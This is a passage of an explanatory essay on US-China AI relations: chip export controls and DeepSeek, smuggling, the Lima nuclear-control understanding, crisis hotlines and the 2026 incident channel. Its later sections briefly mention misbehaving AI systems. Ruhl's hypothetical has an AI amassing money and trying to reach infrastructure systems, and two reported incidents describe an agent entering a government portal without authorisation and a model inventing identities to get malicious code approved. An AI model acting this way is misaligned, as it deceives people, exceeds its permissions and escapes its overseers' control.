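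DeepSeek published its efficient methods, so an American company could use them too, on ten times as many chips. Cheaper AI may also lead people to use more of it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment thought export controls would almost certainly still matter.

*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND and first published in The Wire China, argues instead that DeepSeek succeeded through gaps in the controls. It points to chip smuggling and to the sale of chips that matched American performance despite the 2022 rule. The clearest example is the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until the United States revised the rule in October 2023. Chips last for years, so a model that DeepSeek trained in 2024 is weak evidence of the revised rule's effect.

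The best evidence for this reading came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Tim Fist, in his own testimony to the committee, quoted Liang as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. Liang had little obvious reason to make American policy look effective. He might have been complaining in the hope of getting the controls lifted, but he would hardly have bothered unless they hurt the company.

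This second reading also has a weakness, because if its defenders attribute every Chinese success to a loophole, no success could count as evidence against the controls. The loophole explanation is convincing for V3 because the loophole and the chips are known and the dates fit. Its defenders would need to show the same for later models.

The evidence suggests that the controls made compute scarcer for DeepSeek but didn't stop it from training a strong model. This is a more modest claim than either side made in January 2025. In September 2026, Wessner (2026) similarly concluded in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls as a whole can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, so the United States also has to invest in its own innovation. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how the United States uses the time.

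DeepSeek's release is also relevant to an argument the Bulletin published the same month. In *Memo to Trump*, Cetin (2025) argues that AI changes too quickly for the United States to protect its lead by keeping its models closed, and that the country should instead use open-source development to try to shape the tools and standards that everyone else builds on. Cetin does not discuss DeepSeek or chip controls.

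R1 supported Cetin's point about speed, since DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months even though OpenAI kept o1 closed. It gave less support to his hope that openness would favour the United States. DeepSeek released several smaller versions of R1, two of them based on Meta's open Llama models, so a Chinese company had used American openness to attract developers to its own work. Cetin could reply that this is the contest he described, and that the United States would lose it by withdrawing.

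### Reversals, smuggling and remote access

R1 made the H20 more valuable because reasoning models produce a lot of text before they answer, so they take more compute to run. Chinese companies found the H20 most useful for running models. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted pending orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. IFP also argued that the supercomputer on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably broke a separate rule against using American chips in very large Chinese machines. If so, using the H800s there was illegal even if DeepSeek had bought them all legally.

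The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that sales to China would need a licence, which in effect stopped them. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. It is hard to defend a control as a security measure if the government will waive it for a share of the revenue, and such a control gives China a strong reason to develop its own chips in case Washington changes its policy again.

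Enforcement had problems too. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is based. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, although Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

Estimates of chip smuggling to China are large. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Simi Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimated the smuggling at $10 billion and said that some of the chips had reached the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified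 to Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

These two figures don't match. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run a million chips, while $10 billion would buy perhaps 300,000. The sources may be counting different things. Either number is far more than the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3, which makes it hard to treat the progress of Chinese AI since 2025 as a test of the controls as written.

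Who has the chips also matters. In an NPR interview, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Allen, who once helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argued that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. A military user might need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers.

Chinese companies also used advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in overseas data centres. In *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, Kurland (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute. The rule is difficult to enforce for the same reason Sherman saw with software and data, which is that no goods have to cross the border. Officials must instead find out who is renting the chips, and customers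 can hide behind shell companies, which is easier than hiding a warehouse full of smuggled servers.

Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, called the November rules the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes, but thought significant ones remained. The government's commitment is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between making technology deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts an outcome between the two.

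## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and what could follow?

On 16 November 2024, two months before he left office, President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru. They agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House statement quoted in Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

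China's account of the meeting included the commitment on nuclear weapons. China had never stated this commitment before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it, without success. That July, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. China has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should make the first concessions, which may explain some of its reluctance.

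The Lima understanding between Biden and Xi is not a treaty and has no legal force. It rests on what the two governments published after a 90-minute meeting, and either could drop it without notice. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the understanding an important first step.

### From sensor to launch order

If a satellite detected heat that could come from missile engines, officers would check the alert. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, so an American president might then have ten minutes or less to respond. AI could be used at every stage.

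| Stage | What people do now | What AI could do | Does the Lima wording cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Check signals from satellites and radars | Classify the signals and discard false ones | No |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine the evidence and estimate the targets | No |
| Advice | Brief the leader on possible responses | Rank the responses and predict the enemy's reaction | No |
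| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Choose in the leader's place | Yes |
| Launch | Authenticate the order and fire | Transmit the order or assign targets | Unclear |

Errors at the early-warning stage have nearly caused disaster. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Better software might have recognised the reflections, or it might have reported the five missiles with great confidence, because developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack on which to train or test it.

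Decision-support software provides assessments and advice by gathering, filtering or interpreting information for the person who makes the decision. A president could have complete control over the final choice and still know only what the software had selected. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the Lima wording by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. China has accepted the narrower Lima wording.

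The agreement is unclear about the launch stage because Biden and Xi did not define human control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A leader who switches on such a system makes a decision hours or days before anyone knows whether there is an attack. Either government could say that this counts as human control or that it doesn't.

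The commitment on nuclear use also doesn't cover conventional weapons. An autonomous drone could start a crisis by sinking a submarine that carried nuclear missiles, even though a human would still decide how to retaliate.

Human control is harder to verify than compliance with older nuclear agreements. American satellites can photograph Chinese missile silos, but they can't show what software runs in a command bunker, and neither government would let the other inspect it. Even an honest government would struggle to prove it had kept its promise, since it could change the software after an inspection. The two governments could at least tell each other what they mean by human control and which stages they have automated. That would rely on trust, but it would make later misunderstandings less likely.

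### The Bulletin's warning about black boxes

The head of US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, said that a human would always make the final decision, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support it. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board then warned in its January 2026 Clock statement that even with a human always in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger". Users of a black-box system can see its answers but can't check how it reached them.

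The board did not say how much dependence is too much or give an example of a nuclear force that already depends on AI in this way. But its reasoning makes sense given how little time an attack allows. An officer with ten minutes left can't test a surprising answer against other evidence, as they could with a day to spare. They have to accept the answer or ignore it, and ignoring a warning of nuclear attack takes unusual nerve. Falcone's "Memo to Trump", which the Bulletin published in the winter of the Lima meeting, had asked the government for AI guidelines specific to nuclear command and control. Such guidelines could cover the early stages that Biden and Xi left out of their agreement.

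A sceptic could reply that the Lima understanding was unnecessary. Few leaders would want to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so they give up nothing by promising not to. On this view, the danger comes from miscalculation and arms racing. If AI helped the United States find China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, Chinese leaders might fear losing their whole arsenal in a surprise attack. They could respond by building more warheads, or by preparing to launch as soon as they received a warning of incoming missiles. Either response would make nuclear war more likely, even though humans would make every decision.

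The sceptic is probably right about motives, though Perimeter shows that a frightened enough government will automate part of the process. But the two dangers are connected, because a country that plans to launch before enemy missiles land has only minutes to decide, and that lack of time is the main reason to rely on software. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards such a posture. If that is correct, China's dependence on automated warning is likely to grow even if Xi keeps his promise.

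### Why the existing hotlines fail

In a false alarm, each government would want to ask the other what was happening. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, argued in a 2024 essay for the Bulletin that US–China hotlines are not good enough for this. Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Beijing did not have one until 1998, and their militaries did not get a separate link until 2008.

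Ruhl found that Beijing did not answer the hotlines during several crises. The systems are also too slow, and "hotline" may be the wrong word for some of them. Their designers did not build them to survive an attack, so nobody can be confident that they would work in a war. Ruhl wanted the two countries to agree on how to use hotlines, set up a faster dedicated channel and protect the equipment together.

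Better engineering can make a crisis link faster and sturdier, but it can't ensure that anyone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the telephone worked. Chinese officials have tended to suspect that crisis links mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and they would prefer to discourage those operations.

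### A hotline for AI incidents

In a separate Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI accidents, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing hotlines. One of his models was the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. An AI version could require each country to notify the other of major training runs and new military AI systems.

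He described two emergencies:

- **A stray weapon.** An American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that whatever the system does next is unintended.
- **A civilian system out of control.** China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States may have only minutes to act together.

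Ruhl acknowledged that China has a history of ignoring crisis links, but thought this might be an even stronger reason to build a habit of using them. That history is a reason to want the habit, but it doesn't show that another hotline would create it.

Beijing would probably not answer a call about the stray weapon, since it has failed to answer in earlier military confrontations near China. Chinese officers would also have little reason to believe a message that the weapon had strayed, because a government that had sent it deliberately would say the same thing. Ruhl points out, however, that the military link was reportedly used in 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack and General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart. China may be more willing to listen when it is the one that is worried.

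The civilian emergency is more promising. Neither government would be to blame, both would be in danger, and China would make the call. Regular notices could help too, because staff who exchange routine messages every week are more likely to answer an urgent one. But notice of training runs would be hard to get, since American companies would have to reveal their plans to a rival. Ruhl's fallback of using the existing hotlines is the weakest part of the proposal, because it would have every fault he had listed in the Bulletin. A separate channel between technical officials could avoid some of those faults.

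### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed until Trump and Xi revived them at their Beijing meeting in May 2026. At first the two governments described the result differently. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on talks between the two governments. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* came out. But according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

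Preparations for the talks took all summer. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American delegation, although China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. Officials met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

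During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese government called it "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement did not use it.

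The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). That memorandum is closer to the subject of Ruhl's Bulletin essay, while the incident channel is closer to his Lawfare proposal. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that contacts between officials and militaries could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone.

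The new channel has no list of events to report. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two incidents from the summer illustrate the problem. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither incident was aimed at China, so the United States would have reported nothing under a narrow rule, while a broad rule would require it to keep telling Beijing about its own companies' failures. The 1971 agreement avoided some of this trouble by naming the events that required a call.

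Neither government wanted much more than a communication channel. Trump had dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of spreading fear to help the United States. Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A promise to report accidents suits governments that reject limits on AI development because it doesn't require them to slow down.

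By November, Bessent was describing more ambitious cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". If they do, the exchange could do more for safety than the hotline, which can only limit the damage from an accident that testing could have prevented.

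### Chip disputes and the talks

Chips have come up around these talks from the beginning. In Lima, Xi spent much of his opening statement on technology and criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a limited set of technologies. He still agreed to the commitment on nuclear weapons. Ruhl had hoped AI agreements could be kept separate from chip disputes in this way, and recommended an AI hotline partly because the two countries could discuss it without immediately touching on chip controls.

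In May 2026 Trump and Xi left chip controls out of their summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing, which felt less urgency about getting the controls lifted as China worked to supply itself. Bessent later said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, which fits that explanation. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for the AI security talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they predicted that tighter controls would follow.

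The prediction was right. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Three days later Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen and met him for an hour. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved. One consultant told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

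The two governments have kept talking, though their disputes remain unsettled. China could still suspend the talks, as it did with arms control talks in July 2024 over Taiwan. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the détente. Mistrust may do more damage to the talks than the chip restrictions. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An official who believes that will be careful about sharing test methods, since a rival can learn what a model can do from a test that reveals its dangerous abilities.

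### From Lima to Shenzhen

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

This covers far more weapons than the Lima understanding, including the drones that Biden and Xi's nuclear commitment left out. It is also weaker in one respect, because a person can be *involved* in a decision that AI makes without *controlling* it, as when an officer approves a list of targets without time to read it. Much also depends on what counts as a major action. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his exact words shouldn't be given too much weight, but little other information is available. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep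 humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

The Lima understanding did not include Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than any other country and which the Bulletin's board had wanted in any talks on military AI. On 19 November Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.
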